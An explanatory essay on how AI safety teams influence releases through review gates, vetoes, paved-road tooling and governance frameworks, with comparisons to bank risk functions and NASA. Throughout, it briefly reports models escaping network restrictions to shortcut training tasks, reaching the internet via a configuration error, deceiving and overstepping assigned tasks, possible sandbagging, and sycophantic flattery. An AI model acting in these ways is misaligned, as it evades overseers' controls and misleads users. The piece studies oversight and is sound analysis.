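# Gatekeeping and enabling: how an AI safety team gains influence over what ships

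## What safety teams do in AI companies, and what influence means

An AI company's safety team works to find and reduce harm from the company's models and products. Its members work out how a model might do damage, build and run tests for those dangers, and report the results to the people who decide on releases. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, whose duties included developing threat models (accounts of who could do what harm with a model), running capability tests, setting risk thresholds and determining when a release needs extra safeguards. Testing continues for most of a model's life. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

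A safety team's work doesn't change a launch by itself, because someone outside the team usually makes the launch decision. A launch is any release of a model, feature or update, to the public or to the company's own staff. The team can try to influence the decision by reviewing launches and holding some back. It can also build tests, tools and defaults that make the safe version of a product the quicker one to ship. The safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI do both.

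### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient model to follow, because Anthropic described its passage through the company at length in its system card of April 2026. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes about a model.)

Training starts with large amounts of text and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. Research staff run this stage, and they want a more capable model without interruptions to very expensive computing. Safety staff want to know what the model is learning to do. At Anthropic, they had an older model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers read the summaries. They found that the new model had occasionally got round its training environment's network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. It attempted this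 in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

Security staff care about this stage too, because they protect the company's systems and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want to copy. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and automatically pauses the work if a model gets online, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Such caution delays researchers' work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. It had already paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

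The next stage is internal deployment, when a company uses its own model, often before any customer sees it. Engineers want the new model in their coding tools at once. Anthropic used to give them access as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour hold during which only a small group had access. In that time, staff from alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), interpretability (the study of their inner workings) and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal weights or cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the teams' single combined recommendation, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

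Fuller testing continued during that use. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested for cyber, biological and other severe risks. Anthropic also had to update its published risk assessment under its safety framework, the company's published rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

At launch approval, other departments push hard for their own priorities. The product team wants to keep its launch date and revenue forecast. Legal staff want a record that will satisfy regulators. OpenAI, for example, designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the requirements of Californian and European law. Executives have to weigh all of these priorities. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they view AI development through commercial, national and human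 "lenses", so a safety finding competes with many other concerns for their attention.

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public. The tests had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and the company gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic noted that its safety framework did not require this restriction, so the decision was a judgement call.

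OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to each next stage. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and examines alerts from employees' use of the model, and outside parties test its most capable models.

### Gates, vetoes and paved roads

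A gate, such as Anthropic's 24-hour hold, is a point that work cannot pass until a reviewer approves it. A veto is the right to stop a launch, not just advise against it, and the people who test at a gate may not have one. Anthropic's testers, for example, made recommendations to the research leaders who decided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under its *Preparedness Framework*. The clearest example of a veto at OpenAI belongs to its board's Safety and Security Committee, which "supposedly" has an effective right of approval that extends to halting a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group.

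A safety team that uses an enabling strategy seeks influence by making safe work quicker or easier for product and research teams. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a simple way to do this, which is to start building protections while a danger is still far from any product. If a product team needs those protections a year later, much of the work is already done.

Enabling teams often build safety tools for many teams to share, such as tests, filters, monitors and secure environments. For example, Anthropic used Petri, an open-source suite of behaviour tests, to compare an early Mythos Preview with competitors' models. Enabling teams may also build a paved road, which is a supported, ready-made way of building and shipping with protections already included. OpenAI's research infrastructure has come to resemble one. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system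 that connects to every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Any job a researcher starts in the ordinary way has this off switch by default.

Vetoes and paved roads are the ends of a range, and a lot of safety work happens between them. Advice is the mildest form of review. Security Magazine's *Learning to say no in your security career* says most security professionals think their role is to lay out risks and costs and let the business owner decide. Required tests or documents go a step further, because work cannot proceed until the evidence exists, even if no reviewer has the power to reject it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A default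 keeps a protection on unless someone removes it, so it can reach teams that would never have asked for advice. Some defaults are strict. For example, model output stops if Control Room itself fails.

Companies that cannot examine every launch closely sort launches into risk tiers, and launches in the same tier get the same depth of review. Low-risk launches go through a fast lane, with little or no human review. A bypass means shipping or testing something without the review it should have had. Self-review means judging work one helped produce, which is a constant risk for safety staff who help a product team and then assess its product. Formal authority is the right to decide under the written rules, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which often lies with whoever has the information.

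### Why people call reviewers the "department of no"

The phrase "department of no" describes a control function with a reputation for mainly refusing and delaying. It comes from corporate information security, though who said it first is unclear. AKF Partners, a technology consultancy, describes meeting development teams who jokingly call their security chief "Dr. No" and the security department the "Department of No". Eubanks (2017), in *KNOW before NO*, was already advising security staff on how to avoid looking like the "no police".

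Control functions earn the name partly because people can see the delays they cause. *What smart business leaders do when cybersecurity blocks progress*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT audit and security, describes a product meeting about an AI feature that could raise market share by 14% in under two quarters. Someone asks whether security has signed off. People groan, a follow-up meeting is held, and the project slows. Everybody in the room can see the lost weeks and estimate what they cost. If the review prevented a disaster, nobody sees it, and nobody can prove that the disaster would have happened. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem, that safety is often harder to measure than capabilities such as solving mathematics problems.

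Blame also falls unevenly. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, observes that security staff know people could lose their jobs after a breach, most likely them. Reviewers therefore bear the consequences of wrongly approving a product, while the product team bears those of a wrong refusal. *Overcoming Security Obstructionism*, a blog post that takes its central term from the security writer Kelly Shortridge, offers the less charitable explanation that some security teams create tasks and metrics because these increase their control over the organisation and raise their standing.

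Others think the label gets the balance of power backwards. Venture in Security's *Security is not the department of “No”* argues that security teams mostly get to refuse minor things, such as dubious browser extensions and small policy violations. Those refusals create a sense of control in a department that is refused more often than it refuses others.

Nearly all of this is practitioners' opinion, some of it from people who sell advice on the problem. Clarke Rodgers of Amazon's cloud business proposes in TechTarget's *AWS on why CISOs should track the metric of no* that security chiefs record how many business requests they have to deny. That number would be useful, but it is hard to interpret on its own. Refusals might fall because product teams have learned to design safely, or because they have stopped making requests.

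### Coverage, detection and effect

A better measure of a safety team's influence is whether its work changes a launch by delaying it, limiting it to fewer people, adding a safeguard, or stopping it. To have this influence, the team must hear of the launch in time to act (coverage), find the problem (detection), and change the decision with what it found (effect).

The rates multiply, so if any one of them is zero, the result is zero. Suppose 100 launches in a year each have a serious problem. The safety team hears of 90 and finds the problem in 80% of those, or 72. If executives change course half the time, the team has influenced 36 launches. If they always ship anyway, the team has no influence, despite its high coverage and detection rates.

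For GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI planned to release in October 2026, the answer to all three questions appears to be yes. Testing found levels of deception that the company considered high, and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. OpenAI then confirmed that it would not release the model, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

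Mythos Preview's 24-hour hold had a different result. Coverage was complete, and because internal use was blocked, the testers' recommendation could feed directly into the decision. But Anthropic reports that the hold did not catch the most concerning behaviours it eventually saw in the model, which emerged only through monitored use by staff. These behaviours were rare and tended to need long working sessions, which the automated tests could not imitate well. Restricting access to a few people also limited the variety of situations in which anyone could observe the model, and the short deadline pushed testers towards blatant failures. Because the hold missed the worst behaviours, they could not affect the decision to open internal use, however ready the leaders were to act on bad news. Anthropic still judged the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it with rehearsals beforehand.

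OpenAI ran into the same weakness in July 2026. According to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026), the company was monitoring internal use of a long-running model when it found behaviour that earlier tests had missed. It paused that use, then restored limited access. The late detection still had an effect because staff were watching and the company was willing to withdraw a model already in use.

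Coverage can also fail in less visible ways. Eubanks describes security teams that learn of a high-profile project just before it launches. By then, plans are hardest to change, even if the team's findings are correct.

### The dispute over the right to stop a launch

Some people argue that when serious money is at stake, only a right to stop the launch gives a safety team influence, because executives who can set advice aside are most tempted to do so when a launch is most valuable. *Not For Private Gain* applies this reasoning to OpenAI's board, calling it crucial that directors making safety and security decisions may consider only the company's mission and not stockholders' financial interests. An adviser's position can also be short-lived. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI folded its Preparedness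 team into other groups in a restructuring ahead of a planned stock-market listing. The reorganisation does not show that the testing stopped, but it does show that the company could reassign the testers.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but objects that a private company should not be making such a decision. If that is right, even a veto held by the company's own safety staff would not be enough.

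The opposing view is that colleagues avoid a team that only refuses, so the team learns little about what they are building. The Cloud Security Alliance article describes staff who preferred to "beg forgiveness" afterwards, and shadow projects that bypassed an unyielding security group. Andy Yolevich, a security officer at Yahoo, argues in Fordham University's *The End of the Department of No* that security staff get more secure products when they share ownership with product teams and act as trusted partners. OpenAI similarly argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", since developers learn from real use. OpenAI earns money from releases, so it has a financial incentive to believe this. Its July pause and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview both lend the view some support, though only for limited use under close monitoring.

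Some advice falls between gatekeeping and enabling. *Saying No*, from ramimac.me, recommends that teams improve how they refuse rather than refuse less often, by giving evidence, offering an alternative, and being consistent enough that other teams can predict the answer.

Much of the disagreement over the veto arises because its defenders worry about effect and its critics about coverage, two factors that are multiplied together to calculate influence. In the invented example above, suppose a veto raises the share of findings that change a decision from 50% to 90%, but product teams respond by hiding work, and coverage falls from 90 launches to 45. The number of launches the team influences then drops from 36 to about 32. If coverage fell only to 70, that number would instead rise to about 50.

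## Authority on paper and authority in practice

A safety team can have the written right to stop launches and still stop almost none of them. To use that right well, the team has to know which launches are dangerous, and the people who know most about a launch are often the ones who want to ship it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They begin with a familiar kind of company, in which shareholders have limited control over the board, and top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions send up. At each level, somebody has the right to refuse but may know too little to use it.

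### A model of the uninformed overseer

The model has an overseer, who holds the formal right to decide, and a proposer, who looks for a project to recommend. In an AI company, the overseer might be an executive or a safety team with a veto, and the proposer a product team. The possible projects all look the same at first, but for each party at least one would be very bad. Both can spend time investigating, and the overseer learns the facts with probability E and the proposer with probability e.

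If the overseer knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the proposer knows them, he recommends his own favourite. She accepts it, because his favourite is worth something to her on average, while a project she picked without the facts might be a disaster. If neither knows the facts, no project goes ahead. So when the overseer doesn't know the facts, her veto changes nothing and the proposer has real authority.

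How hard the proposer works depends on how closely the overseer looks. Let b be the benefit he gets when his favourite project goes ahead, such as new skills or a chance to show his ability. Aghion and Tirole let the cost of effort take many forms. A simple one is ke²/2, where k sets how expensive effort is and each further gain in certainty costs more than the last. The proposer's work pays off only if the overseer hasn't learned the facts herself, which has probability 1 − E. A little more effort therefore brings him (1 − E)b and costs him ke, and he stops where the two are equal:

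e = (1 − E)b/k

Closer oversight makes him work less, since there is little point in preparing a proposal that the overseer will probably replace with her own.

As an invented example of how this affects the overseer, suppose b/k = 1, so that e = 1 − E. She succeeds if she knows the facts, or if only the proposer knows them and his preferred option suits her. If it suits her with probability a, her chance of success is E + (1 − E)ea.

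| Illustration with b/k = 1 | Looser oversight (E = 0.2) | Closer oversight (E = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the proposer learns the facts (e) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Overseer's success if his plan suits her 50% of the time | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Overseer's success if his plan suits her 90% of the time | 0.776 | 0.744 |
| Chance she accepts an unsuitable plan (90% case) | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Chance that no plan emerges | 0.16 | 0.24 |

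Closer oversight helps the overseer a lot when the proposer's plan suits her only half the time. It does slight harm when the plan suits her 90% of the time, because she loses more good proposals than she gains good decisions of her own. Oversight stops helping at about 83%, so it is most useful when their interests diverge. The benefit is a bit smaller than the table shows, because oversight also takes up her time.

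An overseer who mostly agrees with the proposer can do worst by checking a moderate amount. In the 90% case, she would succeed 90% of the time with no checking. If she knows the facts 44% of the time (E = 0.44), her success rate falls to about 72%, and it doesn't return to 90% until she knows them roughly 89% of the time. Up to that point, what she learns doesn't make up for how much she discourages the proposer.

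I'd be wrong to leave the success figures there, though, because they count a bad launch and no launch as equally disappointing.

A safety team can't treat them that way. In the 90% case, closer oversight cuts the chance of accepting an unsuitable plan from 6.4% to 1.6%, and the overall success rate falls only because there is more often no plan. If an unsuitable launch does at least 70% as much harm as a suitable one does good, closer oversight is again the better choice.

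### When a veto has force

The veto is empty only if an uninformed overseer would rather have the proposer's favourite project than nothing, an assumption Aghion and Tirole state in a footnote. If one project would do her real damage, and the proposer can give her evidence she can check, she can refuse everything until he shows that his plan isn't the damaging one. She can therefore use her veto to get information from him even though she started with none. This is an argument for gates that require test results or a safety case, as OpenAI has proposed for large training runs, over gates where a reviewer reads a description and forms an opinion.

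An overseer who holds a veto may also get less information. Suppose the proposer knows something early on that would make her investigation easier. If he shares it, she is more likely to learn the facts and choose for herself, in which case he gets only what her favourite project is worth to him. If he keeps quiet, he has a better chance of getting his own way. He shares only if the fraction of b he would get from her choice is larger than e, his own chance of learning the facts. Under the looser oversight in the table, that fraction would have to exceed 80%. A proposer who holds the decision himself never loses by sharing, at least in the basic model. The veto case is the economic version of the worry that product teams hide work from a safety team that can stop it.

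Time pressure weakens the overseer further. Aghion and Tirole show that the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less the overseer investigates before giving in. They mention thesis examiners who wait for the finished document and then usually have to accept it. The security teams that Eubanks described were in a similar position because they heard of projects just before launch. A proposer may gain by submitting a plan late if the overseer would dislike it, so a sensible overseer looks harder at late proposals.

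Overload has a similar effect, and Aghion and Tirole's model offers a reason why companies tolerate it. A boss with too many subordinates can't check them all, so they can trust that she won't override them, and they work harder. In the model, the best team size for the boss always leaves her overloaded. By the same logic, a company that values its product teams' initiative has a reason to keep its safety reviewers short of time, whether or not anyone plans it.

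One compromise is to let work start without approval while the overseer keeps the right to stop it later. Because stopping work is disruptive, the overseer steps in only when a lot is at stake, and the proposer stays more motivated than under prior approval. OpenAI's pause of an internal model in July 2026 worked roughly like this. The arrangement suits harms that staff can spot and reverse, but it is a poor fit for the theft of model weights, because nobody can get them back.

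### What the model leaves out

Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing. More checks on embezzlement or tax evasion improve behaviour without discouraging useful initiative. Some safety review is of this kind, such as checking that a team ran a required test. The discouraging effect of oversight on initiative applies to more open-ended work, such as finding a product design that is both useful and safe.

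Another simplification in the model is that a party learns everything or nothing, whereas a real safety test can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The overseer's payoff is her company's profit, so harm to outsiders lowers it only if the company has to pay for the harm. She also acts on the facts once she learns them, but safety staff who only advise have to persuade an executive, who may know the facts and still prefer to ship.

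### Departments that others depend on

An older theory from sociology is more helpful for understanding how advisers get others to listen. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) argued that power comes from the division of labour, in which departments depend on one another. In a short 1989 retrospective, *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson traces the idea to a textbook footnote about the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who suggested that power goes to people who can control areas of uncertainty.

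In the finished theory, a department gains power when it copes with an uncertainty that troubles other departments, nobody else can easily do the job, and its work is central to what other departments do. A safety team that can tell whether a new model will help criminals break into networks meets the first condition. It loses power if an outside laboratory can run the same tests just as well, or if launches go ahead without waiting for the results. Expertise brings little influence if other teams don't need it for their own work, which is one reason safety teams build tools that those teams rely on.

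The group tested the theory in small breweries and then packaging factories, chosen because each had the same easily understood set of departments, and Hickson recalls clear results. Later support is more mixed. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* found that executives had high power if they coped with the dominant requirement of their industry. By this logic, if the dominant requirement in AI is to release a more capable model before a competitor does, the people who train models will gain power, and safety staff will gain it mainly when customers, courts or regulators make safety a condition of doing business.

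### Risk managers in two British banks

Banks have long employed risk managers, whose position is like a safety team's because they question the deals that earn their employer money. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) compared the risk groups of two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence on paper, but in practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism.

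Saxon's risk managers kept looking inside and outside the bank for important issues where they could apply their expertise. They then built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, to share their way of thinking with other managers. They kept control of how the tools worked but included business managers' insights and made sure that non-specialists could understand the results. Anglo's group was strong in only some of these four skills. Mikes and colleagues think that two of them can be enough to raise a group's profile in some companies, depending on the company's strategy and structure.

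*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) draws on five years of research at two UK-based banks. It distinguishes building personal connections with decision-makers from adopting, using and reshaping tools, and argues that earlier research concentrated on connections and formal structures and neglected the tools. CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes related research on a risk manager at an unnamed British bank who began as a box-ticker and gained influence over about a decade. A turning point came when she sent 10,000 booklets around the bank that presented her department's view of risk as one for the whole organisation.

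Five years of observation is a good way to see how influence develops, but comparing two banks can't establish what caused it. Business managers may have contributed to Saxon's tools because they already respected the people making them. And because the study examined influence, it doesn't show whether Saxon's risk managers prevented any losses.

### Compliance champions and business partners

In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes looked at more banks in less depth. Between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the financial crisis, she used surveys and more than fifty interviews to study the chief risk officers of fifteen large international banks. Some were mainly "compliance champions", who kept up with regulation and maintained the bank's risk policies. Others had become business partners, with a say in strategy.

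Eight of the fifteen were highly involved in strategic decisions. Mikes judged this by whether they worked to anticipate risks, had a formal process for checking mergers and acquisitions, and often advised colleagues and the board. One had played a pivotal role in the decision to enter the Chinese market.

Mikes also asked whether this influence depended on having sophisticated risk models, and the eight split evenly.

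Four of the risk chiefs ran departments with advanced models and used them to judge how well each part of the bank was performing for the risk it took. The other four had less complete models and relied on long experience of what goes wrong, which they kept current by often visiting the "bowels of the organization". At another bank, the risk department had strong models, but its chief had comparatively little strategic influence. So good measurement was neither necessary nor sufficient for influence.

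Regulators had given all these officers formal standing, but Mikes concluded that their influence on the business depended on the quality and credibility of what they contributed to strategic discussions. Some officers told her that large compliance projects could create a bureaucracy that hindered risk management. Much of this evidence comes from the officers' own accounts, and people tend to overstate how much others listen to them. The study also ended too early to show, in light of the crisis, whether the influential officers had steered their banks away from trouble.

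Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, found a drawback to each route to influence. She used detailed case studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. Risk staff who committed themselves to measurement became a distinct, independent group of experts, but had little to offer on strategic dangers that nobody could measure. Staff who relied more on judgement and scenarios left the boundary between themselves and the business blurred, apparently on purpose, so that they could influence its decisions. They gave up some of the mystique of technical expertise, and such closeness can also threaten a reviewer's independence.

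### Strong risk functions and the 2008 crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, come closest to measuring whether risk managers prevent harm. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used public filings to build an index of how important the risk function was in each company and how well the board oversaw risk. The index included whether a company had an officer in charge of company-wide risk and how senior that officer was.

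Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, higher returns on assets and better share performance. From 1995 to 2010, a stronger risk function in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself at other times. Their 2010 draft, which covered 74 banks, reported that those with a high index had held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis.

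The study tested the suspicion that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave real power with the trading desks. The index was connected with losses, which it should not have been if the suspicion were true everywhere. Formal status therefore seems to matter, although a senior title may partly reflect influence that an officer already had. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research by Keys and colleagues, who found lower mortgage default rates at lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

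A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a stronger risk officer, without the officer causing the caution. There is some sign of this. Banks with high tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that changes in banks' appetite for risk couldn't entirely explain their results. They accept that the effect of a bank's risk appetite is very hard to separate from the effect of its risk officer, and that both probably matter.

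### How far banks resemble AI developers

AI companies most resemble trading firms in their incentives. Traders earn bonuses from risks that usually pay off but occasionally cause enormous losses, and AI staff can gain from a quick launch whose dangers show up later. Outsiders also struggle to judge either business from its public accounts.

The comparison with banks is weaker on measurement. All fifteen of Mikes's risk officers thought market risk, the danger of losses from price changes, could be managed with models, because there is a long record of prices. Only half thought numerical models were essential for operational risks, such as failed systems or human error. Dangerous AI capabilities are more like operational risks, because there are few past disasters from which to estimate the next. A bank's losses also show up in its share price within days, while an AI model may injure people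 who have no connection with the company's shareholders. And there are too few leading AI developers to repeat a statistical comparison of 72 firms.

AI safety teams may have an advantage over bank risk managers because they often produce the crucial information themselves. The staff who tested Claude Mythos Preview learned things about the model that no product team could have told them, so they depended less on the proposer than the overseer does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Safety teams would still depend on product teams to learn who will use a model and what it will connect to.

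Spaceflight may be a better comparison for the engineering side. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, describe NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs unmanned missions. It lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, one because of a mix-up between English and metric units. Its risk staff had concentrated on quality checklists. The laboratory then hired an experienced engineer, Gentry Lee, to oversee mission risks. Many managers at the agency regarded risk management as the "business prevention department", and Lee had to persuade brilliant colleagues, who were used to being right, to think about everything that could go wrong.

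Kaplan and Mikes have studied many man-made disasters and report that decision-makers repeatedly failed to act on warning signs. In their view, getting an organisation to act on a risk is harder than identifying it. Lee believed he would never have received the authority or resources for his work if several NASA missions hadn't already ended in catastrophe.

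## Setting up a review that can stop a release

Gentry Lee got his authority because missions had already failed. A company that wants its reviewers to have authority before anything fails has to settle the details, including which launches they review and who can overrule them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example because it covers nearly every step. It deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

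### What sets off a review

The simplest trigger for a review is a list of launches that always need one, such as new frontier models. Product teams can't easily argue with a list, but the list may miss an old model that becomes dangerous when customers can do more with it. A company can instead review whatever looks dangerous, but then someone has to guess what a review would find before deciding whether to hold one.

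OpenAI combines the two. Its framework covers every frontier model it plans to release and powerful new agents, even if only staff will use those agents. It also covers changes in access that make earlier safety reports outdated, such as publishing a model's weights. Smaller updates need review only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, has the final say on whether an unclear case needs review.

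Reviewing every small update in full would close the remaining gap, but it would leave reviewers as overloaded as the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, with little time to learn anything the product team hasn't told them. A short standard check on every update takes less time, though it works only if someone has thought to include the right tests.

### What evidence reviewers can demand

A product team's own description may be enough for a minor feature. For anything bigger, Aghion and Tirole's model suggests using evidence that reviewers can check themselves, such as test results.

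Under OpenAI's framework, staff first compile a Capabilities Report from automated tests. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker might get round the refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to make it do more. The advisory group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If a model crosses a danger threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report listing each way the model could cause severe harm, the protection against it, how well that protection works and how much risk remains.

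Tests check only what somebody thought to check. In a safety case, the writers must also explain why the evidence is sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. Because they're arguing for their own release, a reviewer needs the time and skill to look for what they left out.

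### Who sets the pass mark, and when

A company should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise people who want to launch will be tempted to choose a mark the model has already met. OpenAI sets scores for its automated tests in advance, but the advisory group then makes a "holistic" judgement from all the evidence.

Outsiders can check a fixed score more easily than a reviewer's judgement, but a model may pass a badly designed test and still be dangerous. Judgement can correct for this, although people under pressure can also use it to explain away a bad result. One compromise is to let reviewers fail a model that passed the tests but not pass one that failed them. OpenAI has leaned towards caution by treating models as dangerous when it couldn't rule the danger out. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that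 it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, its highest level, in a forthcoming model called Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, after more tests.

The product team shouldn't set its own pass mark, but giving that job to senior executives doesn't fully solve the problem. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the company's leadership approves them, so the executives who decide whether to launch a model also control the standard it has to meet.

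### Who decides, and who can overrule them

If the chief executive decides, one person weighs the benefits against the dangers and answers for the result, but that person also feels the commercial pressure most. A safety chief with a veto is better protected from that pressure but may block too many launches, since reviewers get little credit for the ones that go well. A company can also require several senior people to agree, so that any one of them can stop a launch. Each may then assume that another has read the evidence closely.

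The leading developers have chosen different arrangements. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the table below follow the 2025 versions of their safety frameworks. Both companies revise these documents, so who decides may have changed since then.

| Decision | Who decides | Role of the board or other overseers | Can safety staff stop it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release at OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board can reverse the decision | No |
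| Frontier training run at OpenAI, under guidelines of September 2026 | Senior leaders, each with a veto | The board's safety committee can see the safety case | Yes, through the head of safety |
| Release at Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision before it takes effect | Only if that officer counts as safety staff |
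| Release at Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, which must find the safety case adequate | Not specified separately | No |

OpenAI's framework explicitly lets leadership decide on a release without the advisory group taking part, and the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting can lose the seat without anyone overruling the objection. The safety staff who supply the group's evidence depend on the same leaders. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

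The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include approving decisions to train or deploy models, which is close to a veto. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Unlike the staff who tested Claude Mythos Preview, he had the standing to refuse a launch, but he also shared responsibility for the research that produced the models he had to approve.

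OpenAI's board has a four-member Safety and Security Committee that sits above the company's executives and can halt a release. Its leader, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that it can also request delays until the company meets certain conditions. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024, which made it look more independent. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure as a more conventional business, so the committee is harder to abolish quietly than an internal advisory group.

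Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper. Nobody outside the company has seen the committee use its power. That power might still work if executives drop dangerous plans because they expect a refusal, but the committee might also hear too little to refuse anything. Calvin hoped the committee would be able to hire its own staff, which would help it learn more about the company's plans.

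### Recording exceptions and protecting time

Some launches will go ahead although reviewers have doubts. A written exception for each one takes little effort and makes one person answerable for the risk. An absolute ban on such launches would eventually block something sensible, and people would then look for a way round it. When exceptions are informal, nobody knows afterwards who accepted the risk.

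OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also writes down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. With those conditions on record, the team knows when to reconsider the decision. For example, an exception that made sense for 1,000 trusted users may not be justified for the general public.

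Review time is harder to protect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fast track for urgent dangers but no minimum period for an ordinary review. A product team can plan for a fixed period, but a short one steers testers towards blatant failures, as Anthropic found with its 24-hour hold. The starting point matters a lot, because if the company counts back from the launch date, a team that hands over its evidence late gets a shorter review. If the company counts forward from the day the evidence is complete, late evidence delays the launch instead.

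A company can also decide in advance what happens if the reviewers run out of time. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts about dangerous model behaviour go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. A release review could follow the same principle by blocking the release if the reviewers haven't reached a decision by the deadline.

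### GPT-4o: the launch that went ahead

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a frank account of how the update got through review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

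Before launch, the model went through four kinds of check. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced model designers talked to it at length, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, could block the launch. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version so that the company could compare their reactions with those of people using the old one.

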